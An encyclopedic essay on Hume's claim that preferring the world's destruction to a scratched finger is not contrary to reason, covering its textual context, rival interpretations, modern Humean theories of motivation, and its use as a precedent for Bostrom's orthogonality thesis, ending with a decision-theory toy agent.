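# Hume's claim that preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason, and its use in AI risk writing

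## The sentence, the book it comes from and the claim about AI it is used to support

In the second of the three books of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) claims that if he were to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", his preference would not be contrary to reason. The *Treatise* was his first publication, and he brought it out anonymously in 1739 and 1740. Philosophers disagree about what he meant by the claim. In recent years, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have cited Hume, and in at least one case this very remark, as a precedent for the idea that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, including one that would be catastrophic for people. Whether the remark can be used this way depends a good deal on what Hume meant by "reason" and "passion", because he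 used both words in senses they no longer have in ordinary speech.

### The book

Hume began the *Treatise* in 1734, aged twenty-three, at La Flèche in France. On the title page he described it as an attempt to introduce the experimental method of reasoning into moral subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* (2001), "moral" at the time covered anything to do with human nature, not only ethics. Much of the book would now count as psychology, since Hume wants to find out by observation how people think, feel and act. It is harder to settle whether he also tells them how they ought to think and act. Qu and Radcliffe, in the entry that has since replaced the 2001 one, also titled *David Hume*, think that he does offer norms, but add that scholars dispute how he can, given so descriptive a method. It is similarly unclear whether the finger sentence is descriptive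 or normative.

Books 1 and 2 of the *Treatise*, on the understanding and the passions, appeared in January 1739, and Book 3, on morals, followed at the end of October 1740. Scholars cite the work by book, part, section and paragraph, a convention set out in Hume Studies' *Bibliographical Note*. The finger sentence is at 2.3.3.6, the sixth paragraph of the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. In that section Hume attacks philosophers' old habit of describing human life as a fight between reason and passion and urging everyone to side with reason. His best-known line on the subject, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", appears two paragraphs before the finger sentence.

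The book's reception disappointed Hume, who later wrote that it "fell deadborn from the press". This was an exaggeration. Norton, in *The Bibliothèque raisonnée Review of Volume 3 of the Treatise*, counts five notices and four reviews of the first two volumes, though only one journal reviewed the third. The book also gave Hume a reputation as an atheist and a sceptic, which opponents used against him when he applied for a chair at Edinburgh in 1745. He never published a second edition, and in 1775 he had his publisher insert a notice asking readers to look for his philosophy only in his later works.

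That notice matters a little for anyone who quotes the finger sentence as Hume's settled opinion. In 1757 he published *A Dissertation on the Passions*, a short reworking of Book 2 of the *Treatise*. As Qu and Radcliffe report, he dropped his arguments that reason alone moves nobody to act and that reason and passion can never conflict. The finger sentence comes from the part of Book 2 that contains those arguments. In his second *Enquiry*, the 1751 work on morals, he does repeat that reason is inert, but briefly and without arguing for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought the arguments too dry for the wider public he was now writing for; he told a friend in 1751 that the philosophical principles of the *Treatise* and of his first *Enquiry* were the same. This matters less for the question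 of precedent, because a thought can be a precedent for a later one even if its author turned against the book it appeared in.

### Impressions, ideas, passions and reason

Hume calls everything in the mind a "perception". In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the section that opens the *Treatise*, he divides perceptions into impressions and ideas, and says that everyone will recognise the difference as that between feeling and thinking. In the older Stanford entry's example, the pain of a sunburn you have now is an impression, and your memory of last year's sunburn is an idea.

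Hume thinks ideas are copies, so nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having eaten some. He allows one exception, a missing shade of blue that a person might be able to imagine from its neighbours, but he doesn't change his view because of it. A copy can be unfaithful. If you remember a sunburn on your right shoulder as having been on your left, your idea is wrong. The pain itself was not a copy of anything, so it could not be wrong. Hume's sentence about the scratched finger depends heavily on this difference.

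Hume counts passions as impressions. He uses the word for desires, aversions and emotions of every strength, though it now suggests rage or a love affair. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he lists desire and aversion, grief and joy, hope and fear. If remembering last year's sunburn makes you afraid of another and inclined to sit in the shade, the fear and the inclination are both passions.

Many passions are hardly felt. Hume's examples of these calm passions include kindness to children and the love of life, and he thinks people regularly mistake them for reason because they cause so little emotion. A mother who saves money each month for her child's schooling, with no particular feeling as she does it, is acting on a passion in his sense. So when Hume calls reason the slave of the passions, he isn't recommending that people act on strong emotion. He admires people in whom the calm passions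 usually prevail over the violent ones, and calls this trait strength of mind.

Reason is the narrowest of these terms. Hume defines it in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3, as "the discovery of truth or falshood." He recognises only two ways of making such discoveries. One is to compare ideas with each other, as a merchant does when he adds up what he owes. The other is to learn from experience what causes what, as people do when they find that aspirin relieves a headache.

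Hume's definition of reason is much narrower than what most people now mean by being reasonable, which usually includes being fair, moderate and sensible about what is worth wanting. If one accepts his definition, the finger sentence is much less shocking, because a faculty concerned only with truth and falsehood has little bearing on a wish. The contentious claim is that nothing else counts as reason. Qu and Radcliffe note that critics, including Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, think that he defines reason too narrowly and that it might, for instance, also let us grasp certain necessary truths that move us to act just by being grasped. A reader who agrees with these critics can reject the finger sentence without finding an error in Hume's logic.

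### What "contrary to reason" leaves out

Under that definition, a judgment is contrary to reason when it disagrees with what it is about, and strictly, only judgments can be contrary to reason. The phrase therefore means much less than it seems to, and several natural readings of it are mistaken.

Someone who would really let the world end to save a finger from a scratch might well be mad by any doctor's standard, and Hume's sentence is consistent with that diagnosis.

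Hume's sentence is not a moral verdict either. In Book 3 he says that actions can be "laudable or blameable" but not reasonable or unreasonable, and that the two pairs of words do not mean the same. He gives the example of a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly believes it is delicious, and then chooses the wrong means of reaching it. Both judgments are false, and so contrary to reason, but the man is more to be pitied than blamed. A monstrous preference need not be contrary to reason, but Hume could still condemn it. He thought the condemnation came from moral feeling, the disapproval that an impartial observer feels on considering a person's character.

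The phrase "contrary to reason" applies to particular judgments, not to people's intelligence, and a brilliant person can be wrong about the time of a train. The man who prefers his finger to the world might have every fact right, including exactly what a scratch feels like and exactly how many people would die. His preference would not show whether he had reasoned well or badly. Hume writes that in such cases the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion, and people who quote the finger sentence alone tend to leave out that reason cannot justify the preference.

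The sentence is also not a defence of selfishness, though it is easy to read it as one. In the next sentence, Hume says it is equally not contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. He then says the same of preferring his own lesser good to his greater one, which most people would call foolish rather than selfish or generous.

### The modern theory that bears Hume's name

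The Humean theory of motivation, as philosophers now call it, is the view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act and that a separate desire is always needed. I may believe that it is raining and that an umbrella would keep me dry, but on this theory I will not pick up the umbrella unless I also want to stay dry. Many philosophers accept the theory and many reject it, and both sides often argue about it without much reference to Hume.

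Hume says that *reason* alone can never be a motive. Whether this means that belief alone can never be one either depends on how reason and belief are related. On the traditional view, as Qu and Radcliffe describe it, reasoning produces beliefs, so if reasoning cannot move us, beliefs cannot either. Several scholars have challenged this. Hume says that desires and aversions arise from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and the prospect of a pain looks very much like a belief that pain is coming. He also gives a section of Book 1 to the influence of belief, on the passions among other things. Radcliffe, in her own work, defends something nearer the traditional view, answering that for Hume beliefs influence behaviour only where some passion or desire is already present. *Hume's Moral Philosophy* adds the complication that, for Hume, not every belief is a product of reason, since some come straight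 from the senses and some from sympathy with other people.

So there is real but disputed support for attributing the theory to Hume. Even if the attribution were undisputed, the finger sentence would be a separate claim. The theory is about what it takes to move a person to act, while the finger sentence is about whether reason can fault a preference. Someone could hold that all action needs a desire and still think that some desires are irrational, such as the desire to save one's finger even if the world is destroyed. Both claims are often called "Humean", so a writer who cites "Hume" in passing may have either in mind.

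### The claim about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. The name comes from geometry, where two axes are orthogonal if they are at right angles, and a point's position along one doesn't limit its position along the other. If Bostrom is right, a machine that could out-plan any human might care only about, say, winning at draughts, and making it more intelligent would give no assurance that it would come to care about anything better.

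Bostrom's thesis resembles Hume's view of reason and the passions. If intelligence is chiefly skill at finding out what is true and what leads to what, it looks a lot like Hume's "reason", and final goals look a lot like what his "passions" supply. Hume separates the two and says that reason cannot find fault with the passions. He was also arguing against people who held something close to the opposite of Bostrom's thesis. The moral rationalists of his day believed in "fitnesses" of things, standards of right and wrong that are the same for every rational being and bind God as well as mankind. Hume replies in Book 3 that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", and that to prove their case his opponents would have to show a necessary connection between knowing and willing in every well-disposed mind, however immensely those minds might differ in other ways.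 This passage is arguably closer to the modern debate than the finger sentence, since it is explicitly about minds unlike ours.

Hume's sentence about the finger claims that a certain preference would not conflict with reason, while Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims that certain combinations of ability and goal could exist. The second claim does not obviously follow from the first, and Hume did not think that people might want just anything. Earlier in Part 3 he remarks that a traveller who claimed to have met people exactly like the citizens of Plato's republic would deserve about as little belief as one who claimed to have found a northern country where fruit ripens in winter. He would presumably have been just as doubtful about a report of people who preferred the world's destruction to a scratched finger.

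How wide the gap is depends on what the finger sentence means, and interpreters disagree about that. On the instrumentalist reading, Hume means that reason judges the means to an end but never the end itself. On the sceptical reading, he means that reason sets no standards for action at all, not even that one should take the means to one's ends. On the narrow reading, he means only that a passion cannot agree or disagree with truth. A writer on AI who cites the sentence relies on a different claim under each reading, and it is an open question which of the three, if any, gives the orthogonality thesis a precedent.

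## Hume's argument, step by step

Hume begins *Of the influencing motives of the will* with the picture of reason and passion as rivals for control of a person. G. J. Mattey points out in his notes on the *Treatise* that this picture is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, and the Stoics were its most prominent defenders. Hume rejects it and promises to prove that reason alone can never be a motive to the will, and that reason can never oppose passion in directing the will. By the end of the fourth of the section's ten paragraphs, he thinks he has done both. The finger sentence comes two paragraphs later, in the middle of a new and quite different argument, and the two arguments are easy to confuse.

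### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume begins with demonstration, the first of his two kinds of reasoning, which is the comparing of ideas that mathematicians do. He treats it briefly because he doubts anyone will claim that it ever causes an action by itself. His example is a merchant who wants to know the sum total of his accounts with somebody. Arithmetic gives the merchant the figure, but he wants it for his business, to learn what single sum will have the same effect, in paying a debt or going to market, as all the separate items together. The lecture notes in Pomona College's *Hume on Reason and the Will* (2023) add that an honest merchant wants the books to balance and a thief would rather they didn't, though both can use the same arithmetic.

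Reasoning about causes and effects is harder to dismiss, since what people know about causes changes what they do. Suppose a woman with a bad tooth expects the pain to get worse. On Hume's account, she feels an aversion to that pain, which makes her look for anything that might cause or prevent it. If she learns that a dentist can stop it, she comes to want an appointment. If she had learned instead that clove oil would stop it, she would have wanted clove oil. Her reasoning determines which remedy she wants, but the desire starts from the pain she expects. Hume writes that the impulse "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it."

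Hume's evidence is that nobody cares that one thing causes another if they are indifferent to both. In the lecture notes *History of Modern Ethics*, Darwall imagines two people who both work out that they could buy a winter coat at a reasonable price from a mail-order catalogue. Only the one who wants a coat will act on this.

The toothache is a harder case for Hume than the coat, because the woman's aversion came from expecting pain, and an expectation is a belief. In *Of the influence of belief*, Hume says that if only present pains could move us, we would see disasters coming and have no impulse to avoid them, and if every passing thought of pain could move us, we would never have a moment's peace. Nature has taken a middle course, he says, and the ideas that move us are the ones we believe. So a belief that pain is on its way does produce a new passion. Darwall concludes that for Hume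 some beliefs do motivate, "even if at one remove". Hume's wording does not settle how inert he thinks reason is. Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, collects the various formulations and finds a good deal of tension among them. In some places reason is "perfectly inert" or "wholly inactive", while in another a judgment may "obliquely" cause an action when it accompanies a passion. Hume also holds that only experience can show what causes what, and that, before experience, "any thing may produce any thing", so he cannot know in advance that reasoning could never produce a desire. Sandis proposes that Hume means to call inert only the beliefs people reach by reason alone, and that he leaves others, such as moral beliefs, able to move us.

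The most defensible claim in these paragraphs is that knowing one thing leads to another will not move a person who cares about neither. This is plausible, but it is a generalisation about human beings, and Hume treats it as something stronger in the argument he builds on it.

### Whether what cannot move the will can still resist it

In the fourth paragraph Hume infers that if reason alone cannot produce a volition, it cannot prevent one either. He calls this consequence "necessary", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a corollary of what came before. But the inference also depends on Hume's undefended premise that only a contrary impulse can oppose or slow down a passion, and that any such impulse, acting alone, would have produced a volition. Given that premise, the conclusion follows. To hold back a passion, reason would have to supply an impulse that could produce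 a volition by itself, which reason cannot do.

Hume's premise that only something able to move us to act can resist a passion is doubtful. A brake can stop a moving car but cannot set a parked one going. If reason acted on desire in the same way, it could resist a passion without being able to move anyone to act. Hume models the mind on bodies pushing one another, where anything that resists also pushes, but he gives no argument for ruling out something in the mind that only resists.

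Three paragraphs later, he also describes a way in which reasoning can end a desire. If somebody convinces me that the fruit I want tastes foul, I stop wanting it. Hume answers that the desire gives way "without any opposition", so this is not a conflict between reason and desire. That is fair, but it narrows his conclusion. Reason can remove a desire by removing a belief it rests on, but if Hume is right, reason cannot oppose a desire that survives the correction of every such belief.

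Hume still has to explain why people feel torn. A man at a party wants another drink but knows that he has to drive home. Hume would say that this knowledge alone does not hold him back. The man also wants to get home alive, and he knows that the drink makes this less likely, so his two desires conflict. Mattey mentions Locke's rival account, in which a person can suspend the pull of a present uneasiness by reflecting that acting on it may bring a greater one. Hume may well have Locke in mind when he says that reason cannot even "keep the mind in suspence a moment".

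Hume's remark that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions comes near the end of the fourth paragraph and sums up his argument about what moves people to act. Interpreters disagree about the role of "ought" in the remark.

### The argument from original existence

Hume admits that his opinion may look extraordinary and offers to confirm it with "some other considerations", beginning in the fifth paragraph with the claim that a passion is an original existence. Jonathan Bennett, who has put the *Treatise* into plain modern English, renders the phrase as "a bit of the world's furniture". Hume says that a passion, unlike an idea, is not a copy of something. His anger is a state he is in, and it no more refers to something else than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall. For Hume, something contradicts truth or reason only if it is a copy that disagrees with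 what it represents. A statement about a man's height can therefore be false, but Hume thinks anger is like the height itself, which represents nothing. It may seem odd to say that anger refers to nothing, since people are usually angry at somebody, and the narrow reading of the finger sentence depends on that difficulty.

In Book 3 Hume repeats the argument and applies it to volitions and actions as well as passions. He calls all three "original facts and realities", complete in themselves, so they can be neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it. In this strict sense, kind and cruel wishes alike are neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

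As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this argument differs in kind from the earlier ones. It concerns what sort of thing reason can assess, and does not appeal to experience or to forces and impulses. Reasoning can lead people to give up an opinion by showing that it is false, but it cannot dislodge a passion this way, because a passion cannot be false.

Darwall observes that Hume argues for two theses, which he tends not to separate. The first is that reason has no force with which to oppose a passion. The second, which the finger sentence is about, is that reason has no grounds on which to criticise a passion. These theses are independent. Someone could agree with Hume that reason has no force against desire and still hold that some desires are irrational, just as a film critic can condemn a film without being able to stop anyone from watching it.

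### When people call a passion unreasonable

People do call fears and hopes unreasonable. Hume explains this by saying that a passion can be contrary to reason only through a judgment that accompanies it, and that this can happen in two ways.

A passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, as in Mattey's example of fearing a ghost. Or a person acting on a passion may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that will not achieve the end. The Pomona notes give the example of somebody who walks west to get lunch when all the cafeterias are to the east. The lecturer finds it more natural to call this person mistaken than irrational, which seems right and shows how little Hume means by "unreasonable".

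Hume's description of the false supposition is a little too narrow for his own purposes, since a fruit that exists may still taste nothing like what one expected. In Book 3 he describes the error more broadly, as supposing that a pleasure or pain lies in an object that has no tendency to produce it. He also insists there that this error and the error about means are the only two that can enter into our reasoning about actions. If a preference could have some other fault, such as giving things the wrong weight, his claim about the scratched finger might be false.

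Hume then corrects this by adding that, even when a false judgment accompanies a passion, only the judgment is unreasonable. Strictly speaking, then, the belief in the ghost is contrary to reason but the fear of it is not. This gives the finger sentence two possible senses. In the strict sense, its point holds for every passion, and the extreme example is there for shock. In the looser, everyday sense, it claims that someone could have this particular preference without getting any fact wrong.

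### The finger, the stranger and the lesser good

Hume gives three examples. Writers usually quote only the one about the world and the finger, but the other two show how broad his claim is.

The man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratch may have every fact right, so his preference need not rest on a false supposition. He also need not choose his means badly, since letting the world end may really prevent the scratch.

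In the next example, Hume would ruin himself completely to spare "an Indian or person wholly unknown to me" the slightest discomfort. In the finger example he accepts an enormous loss to everyone else for a tiny benefit to himself, while here he accepts an enormous loss to himself for a tiny benefit to a stranger. A reader who thinks reason requires people to look after themselves will object to the second preference, and one who thinks it requires them to count everyone equally will object to both. Hume claims that neither reader can point to a false judgment behind the preferences.

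The remaining example concerns prudence, the care people take of their own good over time. Hume says it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". "Acknowledg'd" means that the person knows which good is the lesser, like a man who knows he would be better off asleep but still prefers to stay up until three watching television. If he stayed up because he believed he would feel fine the next day, he would be making a mistake about effects. The Pomona notes give the example of someone who chooses between two otherwise identical jobs and takes the one he knows pays less.

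This is less dramatic than the end of the world, but it may be the boldest of the three. Many people who doubt that reason requires kindness to strangers would still say that it requires a person not to knowingly sacrifice his own greater good to a lesser one. It is also the one that actually happens. "Men often act knowingly against their interest", Hume writes at the end of the section. Bennett reads this as a comment on Locke, who had once thought that the will always follows a person's view of the greater good and later decided that it follows his present uneasiness. Hume thinks that both influence the will, and that which one prevails depends on the person's character and current state of mind.

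Hume explains the last example with a comparison from mechanics. He says that a trivial good may produce a stronger desire than the greatest enjoyment does, and that this is no more extraordinary than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds "by the advantage of its situation". On a lever, turning force is weight multiplied by distance from the pivot, so one pound hung 101 inches from the pivot (101 pound-inches) lifts a hundred pounds hung one inch away on the other side (100 pound-inches).

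In the mind, "situation" largely means how near the good is. In the next section, *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume writes that "all depends upon the situation of the object", and that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is far off. He adds that other circumstances can strengthen a desire, such as uncertainty, obstacles, or simply being forbidden the thing. The television is on now and tomorrow's tiredness is hours away, so the desire for the lesser good can be stronger.

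The lever comparison explains how someone could come to have such a preference, but it doesn't defend the preference. It fits the man with the television much better than the man with the finger. Nearness might partly explain why the man cares so much about his finger, but Hume describes no circumstances in which a real person would care more about a scratch than about the world.

### The fruit, and how a desire lapses

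In the seventh paragraph, Hume returns to the supposed conflict between reason and passion and uses the example of a fruit to show why he thinks it never happens. Suppose I want a pear on a high branch because I think it will be delicious, and I want the ladder in the shed because I think it will reach. If you convince me that this is a cooking pear, hard and sour, then, Hume says, "my longing ceases", and I lose interest in the ladder too. If you convince me instead that the ladder is too short, I stop wanting the ladder but still want the pear. My desire for the ladder was "only secondary", in Hume's phrase, and depended on a belief about what the ladder would do. In both cases, a desire ended when I gave up the belief it depended on, without any struggle between reason and desire.

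Hume's description oversimplifies the psychology. He says that passions yield "the moment" we see the mistake, yet people still fear spiders they know are harmless. The lecturer at Pomona College raises the case of someone who fears witches without believing in them, and grants only that disbelief in witches normally ends the fear. The lecturer also quotes the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who reworked the example in 1995 with a persimmon. On Millgram's account of Hume, people are simply built so that learning a persimmon is unripe usually stops them wanting it, and a person who still wanted it would be making no mistake. The instrumentalist and sceptical readings disagree partly over whether Hume would call anything about such a person irrational.

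Unlike the man with the pear, the man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger does not base his preference on a false belief. You could tell him more about the people who will die, and on Hume's account this might well change what he feels, since vivid beliefs about pain affect the passions. But if he understood all of this and still felt the same, you would have no mistake to correct.

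### The argument as numbered premises

The list below sets out the whole argument, with an F after each line that the finger sentence depends on.

1. Reason does nothing except discover truth and falsehood, by comparing ideas or by learning from experience what causes what. (F)
2. Comparing ideas moves nobody to act, except by informing a judgment about causes and effects.
3. A judgment about causes and effects moves nobody who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect.
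4. So reason alone never produces a volition (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion, and any such impulse would produce a volition if it acted alone.
6. So reason alone never opposes a passion (from 4 and 5).
7. Only something that represents something else can disagree with truth, and so be contrary to reason. (F)
8. A passion represents nothing. (F)
9. So, strictly speaking, no passion is contrary to reason (from 7 and 8). (F)
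10. Speaking loosely, people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false supposition or comes with a mistaken choice of means, and in no other case. (F)
11. A person could prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger without making either mistake. (F)
12. So that preference is not contrary to reason, either strictly (from 9) or loosely (from 10 and 11).

Hume never states line 11. He takes it for granted, and it says only that such a person is conceivable.

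The finger sentence does not depend on lines 2 to 6. It shares only line 1, the definition of reason, with the argument that leads up to the slave remark. If a psychologist showed that pure reasoning sometimes produces desires without any prior desire, Hume would have to give up his claim that reason never moves the will, but he could keep the finger sentence. Showing that beliefs can motivate would not refute it either. A critic would have to argue that reason does more than discover truth (against line 1), that passions do represent things (against line 8), or that a preference can have some fault besides the two Hume allows (against line 10).

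Hume left much of this material out of the *Dissertation on the Passions*. Mattey finds one paragraph there that summarises the argument about demonstration and causal reasoning. His comparison includes no counterpart to paragraphs four to seven of the *Treatise* section, which contain the slave remark, the claim about original existences, and the finger and fruit examples.

### Calm passions and why people take them for reason

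Hume argues that reason and passion never conflict, so he needs to explain why nearly everyone thinks they do. He points to the calm passions, which people know more by their effects than by any immediate feeling. Reasoning usually produces little feeling too, so anyone who classifies mental activities by how they feel will attribute the effects of a calm passion to reason.

Hume describes two kinds of calm desire. One kind consists of instincts, such as benevolence and resentment. The other is a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such". This second kind is what people usually mean by listening to reason, because it takes in a person's good as a whole and not just what he wants at the moment. The *Dissertation* gives two everyday examples, which Mattey quotes. We say that a man works hard at his profession "from reason", but his motive is a calm desire for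 riches. We also say that a man keeps to justice from reason, but his motive is a calm regard for the public good or for his own reputation.

Hume warns against confusing a calm passion with a weak one. A passion that has become a settled habit, he says, often causes no agitation, because everything else in the mind has already given way to it. No passion is permanently calm or violent. Resentment can be a mild, standing attitude for years and turn violent when someone harms the person. Early in Book 2, where he first divides impressions into calm and violent, Hume admits that the division is "far from being exact".

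Hume also holds that people cannot be wrong about their own impressions, yet a person who mistakes a calm desire for reasoning seems to be wrong about one. To solve this, *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* proposes that people do feel their calm passions, and that a passion is violent when it disorders their usual ways of thinking. On that reading, people mistake a calm passion for reason because it leaves their train of thought undisturbed.

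The same explanation covers the ordinary reaction to Hume's sentence about the finger. Most readers feel averse to the preference it describes, and because the feeling is calm, they are inclined to call it reason. Hume would call it benevolence, or the general aversion to evil, and would expect nearly everyone to feel it.

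## The reading on which reason only serves given ends

Many readers of Hume's section take him to hold that a person's desires supply the ends, that reason works out how to reach them, and that the ends themselves cannot be mistakes of reason. On this instrumentalist reading, the man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger has a horrible end but no defect of reason. His reason would be defective if he tried to protect his finger in a way that he knew would fail. The reading therefore ascribes to Hume a permissive view about ends and a strict view about means, and the text supports the permissive view much better than the strict one.

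### The clause on means

Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions suits this reading well. He adds that reason can never pretend to "any other office than to serve and obey" them, and a servant can do a task badly without having any say in what the task is.

The best evidence for this reading is in the paragraph that contains the finger sentence. Hume lists two ways in which a passion can be called unreasonable, and one is that we "chuse means insufficient for the design'd end". He says the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion that avoids both faults, which suggests that the understanding can condemn a passion that chooses insufficient means. In the next paragraph he repeats the clause without adding that the choice involves a false judgment.

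On its first appearance, though, the clause continues "and deceive ourselves in our judgment of causes and effects". The fault there is a false belief, like that of a gardener who sprays his roses with plain water because he thinks it kills greenfly. Another gardener wants the greenfly dead, knows that soapy water will kill them and has some to hand, but doesn't bother to use it. Hume's clause doesn't cover him because he believes nothing false, yet he is exactly the kind of person an instrumentalist wants to call irrational.

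Hume writes that once I discover that certain actions won't get me what I want, they "must become indifferent to me". The "must" could state a rule or describe how people's desires change, as "my longing ceases" does just before it. The second is more likely, since the paragraph is about why reason and passion never in fact conflict.

### Who credits Hume with the view

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams starts with the simplest version of the idea, that a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve some desire he has. Williams notes that people sometimes ascribe this model to Hume, but he calls it "sub-Humean" because "Hume's own views are more complex than this".

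Williams also thinks the model is too simple. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, so on the simplest version of the model he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams therefore holds that a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief. Hume says something similar about passions founded on false suppositions, so this change brings the model closer to his view.

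Williams then widens what counts as reasoning well beyond finding the means to an end. He even denies that merely discovering a means is practical reasoning. People reason when they work out how to fit several desires into one day, or which of two conflicting desires matters more to them. Someone may also stop wanting an outcome after imagining it more fully.

This gives an instrumentalist more to say to the man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger, since the man may never have pictured that destruction in detail. Williams thinks we seldom know that someone's indifference would survive this sort of reflection. If a patient insists that he has no interest in his health, we may still tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, because we think that at some level he must want to be well. But if nothing in Hume's man would lead him, on reflection, to care about the world,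 then on Williams's account he has no reason to spare it. Williams credits this to "Hume's basic point", which he takes to be that a person can reason his way to a new motive only from motives he already has.

Robert Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) also begins from the instrumental idea that rationality "does not determine what our goals are", in the words of a course handout, *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*. But Nozick also proposed conditions on preferences themselves, and under one of them it is irrational to prefer being dead for no reason at all. Hume would have to reject that condition, since such a preference need not involve any false judgment.

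The view fits most naturally in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. In *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Morris and Ripstein write that the theory, as usually interpreted, treats reason as a means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". They add that a person's interests need not be interests in himself. So Hume's man who accepts total ruin to spare a stranger some uneasiness fits the theory as well as a miser does.

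Philosophers who call themselves Humeans disagree about how much of this is in Hume. John Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, credits him with a rule about means: if you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and don't care about the acts for their own sake, it is irrational to prefer the second act. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, thinks that Hume had no theory of practical rationality at all, and that the "Humean" theories are descendants that carry on the spirit of his criticism. Michael Smith, who has done as much as anyone to develop such theories, also reads Hume as a sceptic about practical reason in *Humean Rationality*. Because the clause on means commits Hume to so little, Hubin's description of the theories as descendants seems safer.

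### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith's best-known contribution is an argument for the Humean theory of motivation, the view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act. He makes the argument in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and it relies on a difference that philosophers call direction of fit.

Beliefs should match the world, as a map should match the town it shows. If the map doesn't match, the mapmaker should correct it. Desires are more like an architect's plan for a house, because they are satisfied when the world matches them. If the half-built house doesn't match the plan, the builder should normally correct the house.

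The talk of "should" and "asking" is a metaphor, and Smith replaces it with a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. If I see that there is no milk in the fridge, my belief that there is some tends to disappear, but my desire for there to be some tends to persist and disposes me to go to the shop.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Anyone who has a reason that moves him to act has a goal.
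2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who has a reason that moves him to act has a desire.

Critics have attacked the account of direction of fit in particular. Amartya Sen described women who were content with poor health because they knew that health care was less available to them than to men. Their desire for better health had faded when they saw they would not get it, which is how a belief is supposed to behave. Smith can answer that he claims only a tendency, but then he needs a way to say which exceptions matter. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal later that year, Philip Pettit argues more broadly that Smith misses the central issue between the two sides and doesn't settle it in the Humeans' favour.

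Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish Hume's claim about the scratched finger. Smith is concerned with motivating reasons, the states of mind that explain why someone acted. He distinguishes them from normative reasons, which he describes elsewhere as norms governing an agent's beliefs, desires or actions. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difference with a man standing on somebody's foot. His motivating reason for staying there is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that this hurts. He also has a normative reason to get off.

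The man who would let the world end is in the same position. His dread of a scratch and his belief about how to avoid one explain what he does. Smith's argument leaves open whether the man has a normative reason to want something else, which Smith treats as a separate question. He was still working on that question in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024), which asks whether intrinsic desires are open to reasoned criticism.

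Smith's desires also differ from Hume's passions, which Hume claims represent nothing. A desire for milk in the fridge has a content, that there be milk in the fridge, and Smith's test compares this content with what the person sees. A philosopher could accept everything Smith says about fit and still reject Hume's claim.

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, thinks that Smith's version is too weak to deserve Hume's name. If reasoning could create a new desire without starting from an old one, he says, reason would look like the master of passion, not its slave. He therefore adds that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include a desire. He defends the theory as a truth about human beings and doubts that it holds for every possible agent. Hume's claim about the scratched finger isn't limited to humans, because it follows from what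 he thinks reason is, not from what happens to move people.

### An agent who prefers the world's destruction to a scratch

Decision theorists often represent an agent's preferences with numbers. Suppose an agent values three outcomes like this:

- no harm to either the world or the finger: 10
- the world destroyed, the finger whole: 1
- the finger scratched, the world intact: 0

The agent has Hume's preference, since 1 is more than 0. Its ranking is consistent because it puts the outcomes in a single order, with no outcome both above and below another.

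The usual way to value a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. A gamble in which the finger gets scratched with probability *p* and otherwise nothing bad happens is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 10(1 − *p*). Certain destruction is worth 1, so the agent prefers it to the gamble whenever *p* is greater than 0.9.

| Chance of a scratch | Value of the gamble | Value of certain destruction | What the agent prefers |
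|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 | the gamble |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1 | destruction |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | destruction |

Suppose that a cat is about to swipe at the agent's hand, with a 95 per cent chance of scratching it, and that the agent can first press a button that destroys the world. If its only options are to press the button or risk the scratch, pressing the button serves its preferences better. If the agent can also reach a thick glove that cuts the chance of a scratch to 20 per cent, wearing the glove is worth 8, and an agent that pressed the button anyway would be reasoning badly about how to achieve its own ends.

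The best choice also depends on the facts. If the cat is placid and the chance of a scratch is 30 per cent, leaving the hand alone is worth 7. If an agent destroyed the world because it overestimated the danger, Hume could call its false judgment contrary to reason. He could not make that criticism of an agent with accurate beliefs and no glove.

The instrumentalist has no stronger objection to a worse set of values. If the agent assigned the world's destruction a value of 9.9 and left the other numbers unchanged, it would rather destroy the world than accept a more than 1 per cent risk of a scratch.

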